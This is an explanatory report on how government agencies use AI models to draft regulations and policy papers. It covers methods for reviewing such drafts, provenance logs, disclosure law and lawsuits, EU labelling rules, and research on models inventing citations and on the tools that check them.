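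New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office has published the most detailed trial. It tested whether a model could draft explanatory notes, which summarise what each clause of a bill does, and covered only bills that amend existing laws. Ordinary software split up the bill and the law it would amend, and the model wrote only the summaries. *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the company Catalyst's account of its own work, reports that the team compared models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team then trained one of the smallest models on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation.

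In the trial, models produced weak drafts from whole bills and much better ones from single clauses. The larger models generally drafted better, but Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* reports that their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst responded by showing drafters several versions to compare. It claimed that drafters could review the drafts efficiently, but nobody measured whether the tool saved time. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial, so they should make fewer errors, but those errors may well be even harder to spot.

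Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) lists routine administration, internal messages and summaries among the office's uses of AI, but not drafting laws. The House of Commons office that helps individual MPs write bills has Microsoft's Copilot Chat but keeps no record of when staff use it, according to Smith (2026), in *Legislative Drafting*.

### Checking the power and the definitions

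Good drafters already check each other's operative text. They need to check more deliberately when a model wrote the draft, because no colleague remembers why each clause is there.

The reviewer first checks legal authority by recording the section of the statute that permits each clause and reading that section in full. Claude's airline draft shows why a quick search is not enough. The draft applied limits of 18 and 30 hours to every flight and described them as "the maximum allowed under the statute". Both numbers appear in the 2016 Act, but the Act sets ordinary deadlines of 12 and 15 hours. It allows extensions up to the longer limits only if the department finds, on the record, that the ordinary deadline is not feasible and would harm consumers.

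The reviewer then searches for each defined term and checks that the definition works everywhere the term appears. They also look for near-synonyms, because a model may switch between "airline" and "carrier" for variety and readers will assume that the two words mean different things. The Next Web's article gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. People make such mistakes too. In 2015 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an insurance exchange "established by the State" could include one that the federal government had set up.

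### References and existing law

A cross-reference must point to a provision that exists and is the right one. Software can check that the provision exists. Amendments also need checking against the existing text, because an instruction to replace words that are not in the regulation cannot take effect. The Code of Federal Regulations contains editors' notes about amendments that failed for this reason. The US House of Representatives already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, whereas a language model would be more likely to guess.

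Checking for conflicts with other laws is harder, because the reviewer is looking for something that may not exist. A model can suggest possible conflicts for a lawyer to confirm or reject, but if it finds none, that proves little, particularly if it worked from old law. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 13 models Thai legal questions that courts had already decided, along with either the current text of the relevant sections or the text in force at the time. For sections that had since been repealed, using the current text cut agreement with the court from 58.4% to 53.9%. For amended sections, agreement fell only on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, not on the 331 where only the wording had changed.

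The models cited the right section numbers with either version, so a check of the citations would have missed the problem. Rule writers should give the model the official text that will be in force when the rule starts, including amendments that have passed but not yet taken effect. This is difficult in some countries. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) notes that many Caribbean laws are not readily available online.

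### Duties, explanations and gaps

"Must" creates a duty and "may" gives a choice, so swapping them can make a rule ineffective. The reviewer should check every "must", "may", "shall" and "should" and determine who is bound. The reviewer should repeat this check after each edit by a model, using comparison software that shows every changed word, because a model asked only to improve the style may change one of these verbs.

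The reviewer then lists each deadline, amount, exception and responsible person in the preamble and finds each one in the operative text. If the two disagree, the people affected may have planned around a promise that is not law. The D.C. Circuit has held that a preamble does not control the words of the regulation. Summaries also need at least one attentive reading. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the first line of a summary Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed for a defence bill amendment included a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself.

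Missing text is easy to overlook in a long and fluent document. The Transportation Department's demonstration reportedly produced a preamble without the regulation it was meant to explain. The best protection is a list made before drafting. It should include the formal parts, such as the authority, the start date and the instructions for amending the code, and every decision officials have made about who is covered and who is exempt. *In With the Old* (2026) applies a similar method to legal forms, using a model to compare a text with set requirements, identify what is missing and ask the user for it. For a rule, officials have to write the list, because a model that writes both the list and the draft can leave the same exemption out of both.

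### Running cases through the rule

Finally, the reviewer invents people in particular situations, writes down what the agency wants to happen to each, and applies the draft to each case word by word. The most useful cases fall just inside or just outside a limit.

Two passages in Claude's airline draft each read well alone but conflict on when a bag's delay begins. One requires a refund if the bag is returned more than 18 hours after the passenger lands, while the other counts the 18 hours from when the passenger reports the bag missing. If a passenger on a domestic flight reports a missing bag three hours after landing and gets it back 20 hours after landing, the first passage requires a refund. The second does not, because it counts a delay of only 17 hours.

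A model can suggest hundreds of test cases, but officials should decide the expected results, because those results are the policy. Some offices also want software to apply the rule. Jersey's drafting office has contributed to work on L4, a programming language for legal rules, in which a chatbot only passes questions to a separate reasoning system. The office also trained a machine-learning tool to find offences in the island's laws, and this exposed poor human drafting, which the office has since improved, according to States Assembly (2026).

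### Three planted errors

Take an invented housing ministry that wants everyone who rents a home to get their deposit back within 21 days of moving out. Its statute lets it set the deadline, define terms and fine landlords who are late up to $1,000. The preamble promises that landlords "must" return deposits on time or face a fine. A model drafts this regulation:

> 1. In this regulation, "tenant" means a person named in a written lease.
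> 2. A landlord may return a tenant's deposit within 21 days after the tenant moves out.
> 3. A landlord may deduct the cost of repairing damage that the tenant caused.
> 4. A landlord who breaches section 3 is liable to a fine of up to $1,000.

| Planted error | Check that finds it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 leaves out people who rent without a written lease | Test case: a lodger with a spoken agreement moves out | Define a tenant as anyone who rents a home |
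| Section 2 gives landlords a choice | "May" against "must"; comparison with the preamble | "A landlord must return" |
| Section 4 punishes breaches of the wrong section | Cross-references | "breaches section 2" |

The draft passes the check on legal authority because the fine is within the limit. It also uses "tenant" consistently, so a reviewer would notice that the definition is too narrow only by considering the lodger's case. Software that just checks that cross-references point to existing sections would accept section 4's reference to section 3. The reviewer cannot fix section 2 by replacing every "may" in the draft with "must", because landlords would then have to make deductions under section 3.

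In a second test case, two tenants share a lease and a deposit, and one moves out in March and the other in June. The regulation does not specify when the 21 days begin, a gap that nobody planted in the text. A careful drafter would send that question back to the ministry, while a model asked to fix the clause would probably pick a date.

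## Recording what the model contributed

A finished regulation looks the same whether a model picked the date on which the 21 days begin or the ministry settled it in a meeting. Telling the two apart later requires a provenance record, a log of which model produced which passage, from what inputs, and who changed and checked it. Without one, South Africa's communications department could not convincingly explain where its fictitious references came from.

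### What belongs in the record

The record should start with the model's full version name and its settings, such as whether it could search the web. The same product can run different models from one month to the next. Carvao, of the Harvard Kennedy School, points out that changing AI vendors may also change what an agency's system detects, plays down or misses.

The record then covers the inputs, including the complete prompts, any standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and the exact version of each document that staff supplied. A model can write a confident paragraph whether it is asked to justify a 21-day deadline or to say which deadline the evidence supports, but only the second prompt leaves room for another answer. The list of documents can show what the model was not given. If nobody gave it the survey of landlords, its draft could not have taken the survey into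 account.

Staff should also save the output exactly as the model produced it. They cannot recreate it afterwards, because the same prompt can give different answers and developers retire old models, often within a year or two.

The remaining entries record who edited the passage and what they changed, who compared which claims with which documents, who adopted the result, and when. The word "reviewed" beside a name is very weak evidence of a careful review. OPM's hiring guidance calls for a documented review, and an agency that reviewed a passage carefully but recorded only that word could be unable to show what it did.

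Agencies will not be able to record everything. A post on Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts need some information about a model's training, to judge whether training exposed it to factors that the statute excludes, and that the rules for buying commercial software make this information hard to get. A log also doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the output. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, told a panel that this "black box" could trouble a court trying to decide whether an agency had reasoned properly, Government Executive reported. The worry matters less where an official checked the evidence for a paragraph and adopted it, since judges do not examine a human drafter's private thinking either.

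### An entry for one paragraph

Suppose the housing ministry's preamble contains this paragraph, which began as a model's draft:

> The ministry considered a 14-day deadline but chose 21 days because landlords told it that repair invoices often take more than two weeks to arrive. In its 2025 survey, 31% of tenants who had complained about a deposit had waited longer than 30 days for it.

The entry for it might read as follows.

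| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | Preamble, part 3, second paragraph |
| Model | Model X, version 4.1, on the ministry's secure service; web search off |
| Documents supplied | File 12, survey report, version of 4 May 2026; file 19, minutes of the policy meeting of 11 June |
| Prompt | "Using only files 12 and 19, explain in three sentences why the ministry chose 21 days." |
| Raw output | "The ministry rejected 14 days because repair invoices often take more than two weeks to arrive. Its 2025 survey found that 31% of tenants waited longer than 30 days. Other countries have had similar experience." |
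| Human edits | J. Marsh, policy analyst, 16 June: named landlords as the source of the point about invoices; limited the 31% to tenants who had complained; deleted the last sentence, which neither file supports |
| Checks made | T. Rowe, statistician, 17 June: opened file 12 at page 8 and confirmed the figure and the group surveyed; opened file 19 and confirmed the reason for 21 days |
| Not checked | Whether invoices really take that long |
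| Adopted by | L. Hale, head of housing policy, 19 June |

Readers of the published paragraph cannot tell that the model had stretched a finding about people who complained into one about all tenants. If a landlords' association later accuses the ministry of exaggerating the problem, officials can use the entry to show that they caught that error. The entry also confirms that nobody tested the claim about invoices, which a tenants' group could raise as an objection.

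Staff will be reluctant to fill in the "not checked" line because an opponent could quote it in court. The line is still useful because the ministry can read it before publication and either find the evidence or, as in this case, attribute the claim to landlords.

### How much detail to keep

An agency could record the model's contribution once for the whole document, once for each section or once for each sentence. Suppose a preamble has 40 sections and 3,000 sentences. A single entry for the document might take 30 minutes. Section entries at 15 minutes each would take 10 hours, and sentence entries at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

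| Level | Staff time | What a reviewer or court can reconstruct | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 30 minutes | That staff used a model, which one, and who approved the result | Which passages came from the model, and what anyone checked |
| Section | 10 hours | The prompt, sources and reviewer behind each part of the argument | Whether a particular figure came from a source or from the model |
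| Sentence | 100 hours | The origin of every claim, and the check it received | Why the text leaves something out |

The minutes are guesses, but under any reasonable assumptions a full sentence-level record will take many times longer than the others, and tired staff would probably fill in much of it by habit. It is more sensible to keep section entries throughout and add sentence entries for figures, legal authority and any other claim on which the decision depends. If there are 300 such sentences, the mixed record takes 20 hours. Software can reduce this time by saving prompts, outputs and successive drafts automatically, but staff would still have to enter their own checks, such as opening the survey at page 8.

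The spreadsheet from HUD's deregulation tool was a partial section-level record. In the staff instructions, HUD (2026) warned that the system would ignore changes outside the yellow cells. Reviewers who departed from the examples provided were told to explain the change "as you would to a co-worker", and the model would put the explanation into the draft rule. A court could see from such a spreadsheet where and why reviewers had overruled the tool. But HUD asked for an explanation only from reviewers who disagreed, so the record has the least detail in the rows where someone might have accepted the tool's finding without opening the statute.

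### The case that US law already requires disclosure

Whether US law requires an agency to publish any of its log of the model's contributions depends on an old line of cases about evidence.

In a 1973 case on pollution limits for cement plants, the D.C. Circuit held that people cannot comment properly on data that only the agency has seen. Later judgments described this as a duty to publish the "critical factual material" behind a proposal. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* adds the duty to explain a computer model's assumptions and concludes that the public arguably has a right to learn how an agency used AI in a particular rule.

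In a 2008 case about radio interference, the Federal Communications Commission had published staff studies with parts blacked out and argued that it had not relied on those parts. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency that relies on a study cannot choose which parts of it to show the public. By the same logic, an agency that cites a model's count of how many comments raised a point should have to publish how the model counted.

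The argument has several weak points. In the same case, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the duty to publish such material stands on "a shaky legal foundation". The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice only of a proposal's terms or its subject, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told judges not to require procedures that Congress had not required.

Privilege is a more practical obstacle. Agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal advice that came before a decision, so that staff can speak freely, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that such documents do not belong in the administrative record. Most prompts and raw outputs are drafts in this sense. The privilege is weaker for purely factual material, so a model's table of comment counts is harder to withhold than a paragraph it drafted.

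Many uses are also too trivial for such a duty. Ascher accepts that the disclosure rules may not reach every use of AI, and Ascher and Lewis leave open how far their own standards apply to modest uses. Nobody expects agencies to publish the working notes of contractors who summarise comments, or to announce that an official used a model to correct commas. Coglianese told Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, that the need for transparency grows as the use gets closer to major policy decisions and as the AI does more of the deciding or informing, which is a reasonable rule of thumb.

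The challenger also normally has to explain what they would have said if the agency had published the missing material, which is difficult if they do not know whether a model was involved.

Challengers to major air pollution rules are in a stronger position because the Clean Air Act expressly requires the EPA to set out the data behind a proposal and the methods it used to obtain and analyse them. They do not have to rely on the cement case.

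### Eleven questions to the personnel agency

Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, made the argument to OPM in 2025, in a comment on a proposed job category called Schedule Policy/Career. The category makes it easier to dismiss career officials in roles that influence policy. The group asked eleven questions about AI, and a provenance record would contain the answers to only about half of them.

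| Question | Where an agency would find the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the agency use AI for this rule, and how? | Provenance record |
| Which product, and why that one? | Provenance record for the product; purchasing file for the reason |
| How did the agency obtain it? | Purchasing file |
| Had anyone trained it further for a particular use? | Vendor or in-house developers |
| What kinds of data had its developers trained it on? | Vendor, which may refuse to say |
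| What prompts or other inputs did staff enter? | Provenance record |
| What did the product produce? | Provenance record |
| What did staff do with the output? | Provenance record |
| How did staff check it? | Provenance record |
| How did the agency meet privacy and security rules? | Security approval |
| Did outsiders develop, modify, supply or use the AI? | Contracts and staffing records |

OPM published the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on 6 February 2026. It had received 40,500 comments and classified 94% of them as opposed. In its digest of comments, OPM says it "reviewed and analyzed" them but doesn't describe the method. It also says it left several unaddressed because they were out of scope, vague or incomplete. An agency could easily leave a question about its software unanswered on the same grounds, although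 Ascher thinks a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure probably entitles its author to a reasoned reply.

OPM may have had little to disclose. Its director, Scott Kupor, told Government Executive (2025) that September that the agency was "barely doing anything" with AI. He also called the comment process the "obvious" next use and said staff did not need to read 40,000 comments by hand.

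### The EPA's general statement

The EPA made a general statement instead of answering rule by rule. During 2025 it added a section on AI to its web page about commenting on dockets, the public files for each rule. A January 2025 copy of the page on the EPA's archive site has no such section. The EPA says it may use AI in certain rulemakings to pick out substantive comments, separate out their arguments, group the arguments by theme and write summaries. It says people supervise the process and draft the responses, and that the comments themselves remain the basis for each response.

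This is more than most agencies have published. But the statement names no rule, model or prompt, so people who commented on a particular proposal cannot learn from it whether a model sorted their comments. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reported that environmental groups had asked for "detailed disclosure" of any AI use in the repeal of the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The groups argued that failing to disclose it would breach procedural requirements and remove a safeguard against error. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026.

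The agency's own inventory of AI uses is hard to reconcile with the statement. *An Assessment Of EPA's Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a pilot at the EPA's Region 8 office in which generative AI summarises public comments and drafts responses. The statement and the pilot are consistent only if the EPA regards an official who edits a model's draft as its author, or if the practice changed after the EPA updated the page in October 2025. The agency says the pilot is not high-impact because the output is not the "principal basis" for decisions.

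### The lawsuits

The advocacy group Student Defense has had no answers from the Education Department. Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking* lists two complaints from 2025. The first, filed on 16 September, concerned comments on changes to a programme that forgives the student loans of people in public service. The second, filed on 2 October, was about the department's rulemaking in general. In it, Student Defense (2025) said it had asked for records showing whether and how the department used AI to analyse comments, and who supplied the systems.

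The group sent two more requests about rulemaking in February 2026, and three in March about the office that handles borrowers' complaints. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to respond. On 4 June, after about three months without a response, Student Defense (2026) announced two more lawsuits. No ruling in any of the four cases was publicly known by early December.

These cases enforce the right to request existing documents, so they cannot settle whether agencies must disclose their use of AI when they propose a rule. If Student Defense wins, a judge will probably order the department to search its files and release whatever is not exempt. The law does not require an agency to create records, so a department whose staff kept no log could search honestly and find nothing.

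Democracy Forward sued OPM, HUD, OMB and the General Services Administration for all inputs and outputs of AI systems that dealt with regulatory comments or with repealing and rewriting rules. Its second suit, against HUD and the State Department, covers records it had been requesting since March 2025. The SweetREX slides and guide that the group obtained do not show what the tool produced for any particular rule. Rodriguez (2025) reports in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that environmental lawyers have had similar trouble finding out why, how and when agencies use AI.

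### Requests for officials' chatbot logs

Some journalists have obtained officials' conversations with ChatGPT. In March 2025 New Scientist published those of Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, after requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year Nate Sanford, a reporter in Washington state, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. City staff had used ChatGPT for work that included policy documents.

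Logs about a draft rule will usually be harder to get. US agencies can claim the privilege for drafts, and the UK Act has an exemption for the making of government policy, although officials must weigh it against the public interest. Litigation can uncover more than a request. According to Government Executive, a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants fell under the diversity programmes they wanted to eliminate.

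Kupor said that OPM staff no longer had to use a personal phone to reach ChatGPT, because their work computers now had it. An agency can search only the records it holds, so it would not find anything officials had typed on their own phones before the change unless they had copied it into the agency's systems.

### How long to keep the record

The US National Archives may let staff delete the prompts for a preamble once the preamble is written, which is far too early for a log meant to defend the rule. Challengers generally have six years to sue, and since the Supreme Court decided Corner Post in 2024, that period starts only when the rule injures them. A company founded in 2040 could therefore challenge a rule from 2026, long after the people named in the log had left. In the UK, applicants for judicial review normally have three months at most, but someone prosecuted under a regulation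 can still argue years later that it is invalid.

The simplest policy is to file the record with the rule's other papers and keep it for as long as the rule is in force. Prompts and drafts take up hardly any space, so the main objection is the legal risk of keeping candid material. But a judge would think much worse of an agency whose staff destroyed the log when a lawsuit was likely than of one whose log contained an embarrassing line.

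### Public registers

Governments also publish lists of the AI tools they use. The US inventories have improved since their early versions. In an early review, the Government Accountability Office found that the inventories contained incomplete and inaccurate data, and that two of them included uses that were not AI. The EPA's 2025 inventory lists 82 items, not all of them public, and Goldberg notes that many are routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents.

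The UK register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, and ministers announced in February 2024 that all departments would have to use it. Each record describes a tool, its purpose, its data and the human oversight. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have added more since. The scheme applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly, so it does not clearly cover an official's use of a general assistant to draft a regulation.

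The registers in both countries have one entry per tool. The EPA's entry on the Region 8 pilot shows that the pilot exists, but not which responses began as a model's drafts. A journalist or lawyer can use a register to find out which agency to ask, but the agency would need a log to answer.

### Labels under the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further and requires a label on some published text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used. The duty has applied to public authorities as well as companies since 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave developers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but did not change the date for this duty.

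The labelling exemption is wide. Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A ministry is responsible for everything it issues, and somebody nearly always looks at a policy paper before it goes out. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be. Had the duty applied in autumn 2025, ENISA could probably have left its threat reports unlabelled, despite their incorrect footnotes, if a member of staff had read them through.

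It is also debatable whether a regulation counts as text that informs the public, since its purpose is to bind people. White papers, consultation documents and explanatory memoranda fit the wording much better.

A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether people wrote the text or reviewed a model's draft. The ministry can tell if it kept a record, which it would also need to prove that it qualified for the labelling exemption. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code on labelling, published in December 2025, asked organisations that rely on the exemption to document the review and name who took responsibility.

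### Why detection software is no substitute

A ministry that doubts its staff's disclosures might run every draft through software that estimates whether a model wrote it. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after reporting that the tool identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the tools misclassified more than half of the essays as AI-written. Official prose is also hard to classify, because many detectors looked for predictable wording, which is common in legal text. GPTZero, a popular detector, once rated the US Constitution as almost certainly the work of AI.

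The best current detectors are much more accurate, and an unexpected result is a fair reason to ask the drafter about it. Some developers also build statistical marks into their models' text that their own software can recognise, though heavy editing or translation can remove them.

Even a perfect detector would show a reviewer only whether a model generated the text. It could not identify the prompt, the documents supplied or the person who checked the figures. If South African officials generated only the reference list of their immigration white paper, as their department says, a detector would correctly not have flagged the body. It would also not flag a sentence that an official wrote using a false figure from a chatbot, but it would flag a model's draft even if a statistician had confirmed every claim.

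## Checking sources, facts and figures

In the housing ministry's log, the statistician could open file 12 because the ministry had written it. Most sources cited in a preamble or policy paper were written elsewhere, and a model may have supplied the reference. A reviewer should make five checks on each source.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What it catches | Case on record |
|---|---|---|---|
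| Existence | Searches for the exact title in a library catalogue or index | Invented sources | Two of the seven studies in the US health department's notices |
| Location | Compares the authors, year, journal, page and link with the real record | Real sources with wrong details | Three more of the seven |
| Support | Opens the source and compares the relevant passage with the sentence | Real sources that found something else | A study of adults, cited on adolescents |
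| Quality | Asks whether the method, population and date suit the decision | Evidence too weak for the purpose | No rigorous evaluation of "body literacy" teaching |
| Contrary evidence | Searches again for studies that point the other way | Selective use of evidence | Research on whether birth control causes infertility |

### The health department's seven studies

HHS cited the seven studies to justify making grant holders teach body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, matched three of them to similar articles in other journals, but those did not support the claims either, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). HHS had cited one for a claim about how adolescents make sexual decisions, but it was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. HHS had cited another, a review of family planning methods based on tracking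 fertility, for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. A reviewer who stopped after finding the right journals would have published accurate references to irrelevant research. Nobody challenged the remaining two citations, but that does not mean anyone confirmed they support the text.

Three quarters of the programme's grant money must go to approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS therefore needed evaluations of actual programmes, and even a genuine study showing that teenagers benefit from understanding their bodies would not have been enough. Crosscheck argues that the bad citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. This is one case, but it suggests that reviewers should start with the references behind a draft's newest or most convenient claims.

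Omitted contrary evidence is the hardest to check because the draft contains no reference to look up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that HHS had cancelled one county's grant partly for not warning teenagers that birth control might cause infertility. HHS had apparently not considered a large body of evidence against that idea. It also seemed to have ignored evidence that frightening teenagers about contraception makes them less likely to use it. A reviewer has to run a new search with a neutral question. A model can help by suggesting the best studies against the agency's position, as long as staff check those studies in the same way as other sources.

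### Doing the existence and location checks

The reviewer should search for the title of each cited work, because a real author's name is weak evidence that the work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes tests from 2023 in which real names were often attached to invented titles. The American report on children's health likewise listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author of a paper that does not exist.

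A working link doesn't prove that a citation is correct, because models sometimes give the right title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as one on orthodontics for a study of heart disease. Asking the model to confirm a source is even less reliable. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case known for its fabricated citations, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real and got a false confirmation.

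The South African immigration white paper would have failed both of these checks. Its body cited none of the listed references, so reviewers could not have checked whether those sources supported its claims.

### Why a spot check is not enough

A busy official might check ten references and, if all ten are real, assume that the others are too. Suppose that k of a document's N references are false and the official checks n at random. The probability of missing every false one is

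C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples that contain only genuine references, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

For South Africa's AI policy, with at least 6 false references among 67, a sample of 10 misses all six 36% of the time.

| Document | False or faulty references | Chance that a sample of 10 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
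|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report | 7 of 522 | 87% | 181 |
| South African AI policy | 6 of 67 | 36% | 26 |
| South African immigration white paper | 102 of 148 | About 4 in a million | 3 |

A spot check of a reference list works well when most of the references are bad, but it is likely to miss a few false ones among many good ones. Officials cannot know in advance which kind of list they have.

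Finding one false reference is also much easier than finding them all. An official who checks 26 of the 67 references will, on average, find two or three of the six false ones and miss the rest. Even after checking 66, there is a 9% chance that the last one is false.

In practice, spot checks probably catch fewer invented citations than random checks would, because people tend to check the references that look familiar. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the citations its models repeated most often were to well-known papers. The share of invented citations rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, and new rules tend to rely on recent evidence.

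Somebody should therefore check that every reference exists. This takes a few minutes each, so a list of 67 is an afternoon's work.

### How often current models invent sources

In one 2023 test, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Those figures are out of date, but language models still invent references.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test without web search. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked the models to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a paper in 35% of their answers and got every detail right in 32%. Across all 26 models, the rate of invention ranged from 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, to 10% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 declined half the requests and invented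 a paper in 21% of the answers it gave.

Even among references to real papers, nearly half had an incorrect author list, usually with the right first author and invented co-authors. No model got every detail of a reference right more than 55% of the time.

The test was harder than most office work. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was a known fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real source to find. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and later ones may do better. But an official who has already written a text would naturally ask a model to find a source for a sentence in it, which is close to what the researchers asked.

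Search helps a good deal, but models that use it still invent some links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten models and agents cited. They counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, the eight models with ordinary search invented 4.8% of their links. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7%, so a long report full of links is not necessarily reliable. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

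The archive test would also help with ENISA's faulty footnotes, since some of the links may have expired. The test is imperfect because the archive does not hold every page.

Models trained to use search may invent citations when search is unavailable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on mathematics problems without internet access. The 2026 versions gave far more citations than the 2025 versions, and more fake citations per answer. The paper conjectures that training with search tools teaches a model to cite sources routinely, and that the model continues to do so when it cannot look anything up. This matters for ministries that run a model on a secure service with web search off.

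Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the default ChatGPT model. The share of citations to cases that did not exist or did not match the names given fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

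| Test | Models | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, medical references, no search | Five models released in 2026 | A paper that no index lists | 35% of answers |
| Rao and colleagues, general research, with search | Eight models from 2024 and 2025 | A dead link with no archived copy | 4.8% of links |
| Rao and colleagues, general research, with search | Two deep research agents from 2025 | A dead link with no archived copy | 10.7% of links |
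| Liu and colleagues, legal drafting | GPT-5.1 | A case that does not exist or has the wrong name | 6.6% of citations |

None of these tests measured how often a real source fails to support the sentence that cites it, so the total share of bad citations must be higher.

In the best-known test of specialist legal research tools, Stanford researchers led by Varun Magesh found in 2024 that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, even though the tools searched real legal databases. The companies have since changed their products, so an agency that buys one should test the current version on questions whose answers its lawyers already know.

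References copied from published work need checking too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit of medical papers, which found that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 did in early 2026. It also cites a study that estimated a rate of 1.9% in 2025 for SSRN, a repository of social science and law papers that policy staff are likely to use.

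### What automatic checkers catch

Software can do much of the work of checking whether cited sources exist. Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy* reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin flagged at least four of the policy's references with a program he had built to find invented citations.

Badalova and Mayr tested five such tools on 104 references, of which they had found 33 to be problematic.

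| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

With RefChecker, staff would have had to look up 68 references by hand and could have accepted 36, one of which was bad. That saves about a third of the work, but after dozens of false alarms, staff may start to dismiss the real ones.

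A newer tool, CiteTracer, did much better in its developers' own tests, catching 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026, *Source or It Didn't Happen*). It has a separate category for references it cannot settle, including blog posts and other sources that academic indexes do not cover. Policy papers cite many government reports, consultants' studies and web pages, so staff would have to check a large share of the references themselves.

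Links are easier to check. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test their own links, the share of broken links in the final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, and it tests only whether a page opens.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton built the most relevant test for legal text. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 model-written statements of what cases had decided. The errors were nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page references, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. Their paper, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explains that a database search can expose the nonexistent and mismatched cases, while finding the other errors requires the text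 of the judgment.

GPT-5, with tools to search legal databases and the web, caught 84% of the errors, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were false. An agency would have to choose between missing more errors and spending more time checking false alarms.

Many of the failures came from limited access to the law. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter. GPT-5 also found only about half of the wrong page references, partly because official page numbers are often available only in commercial databases. A ministry that pays for those databases could probably get better results. The checkers found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in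 the original briefs.

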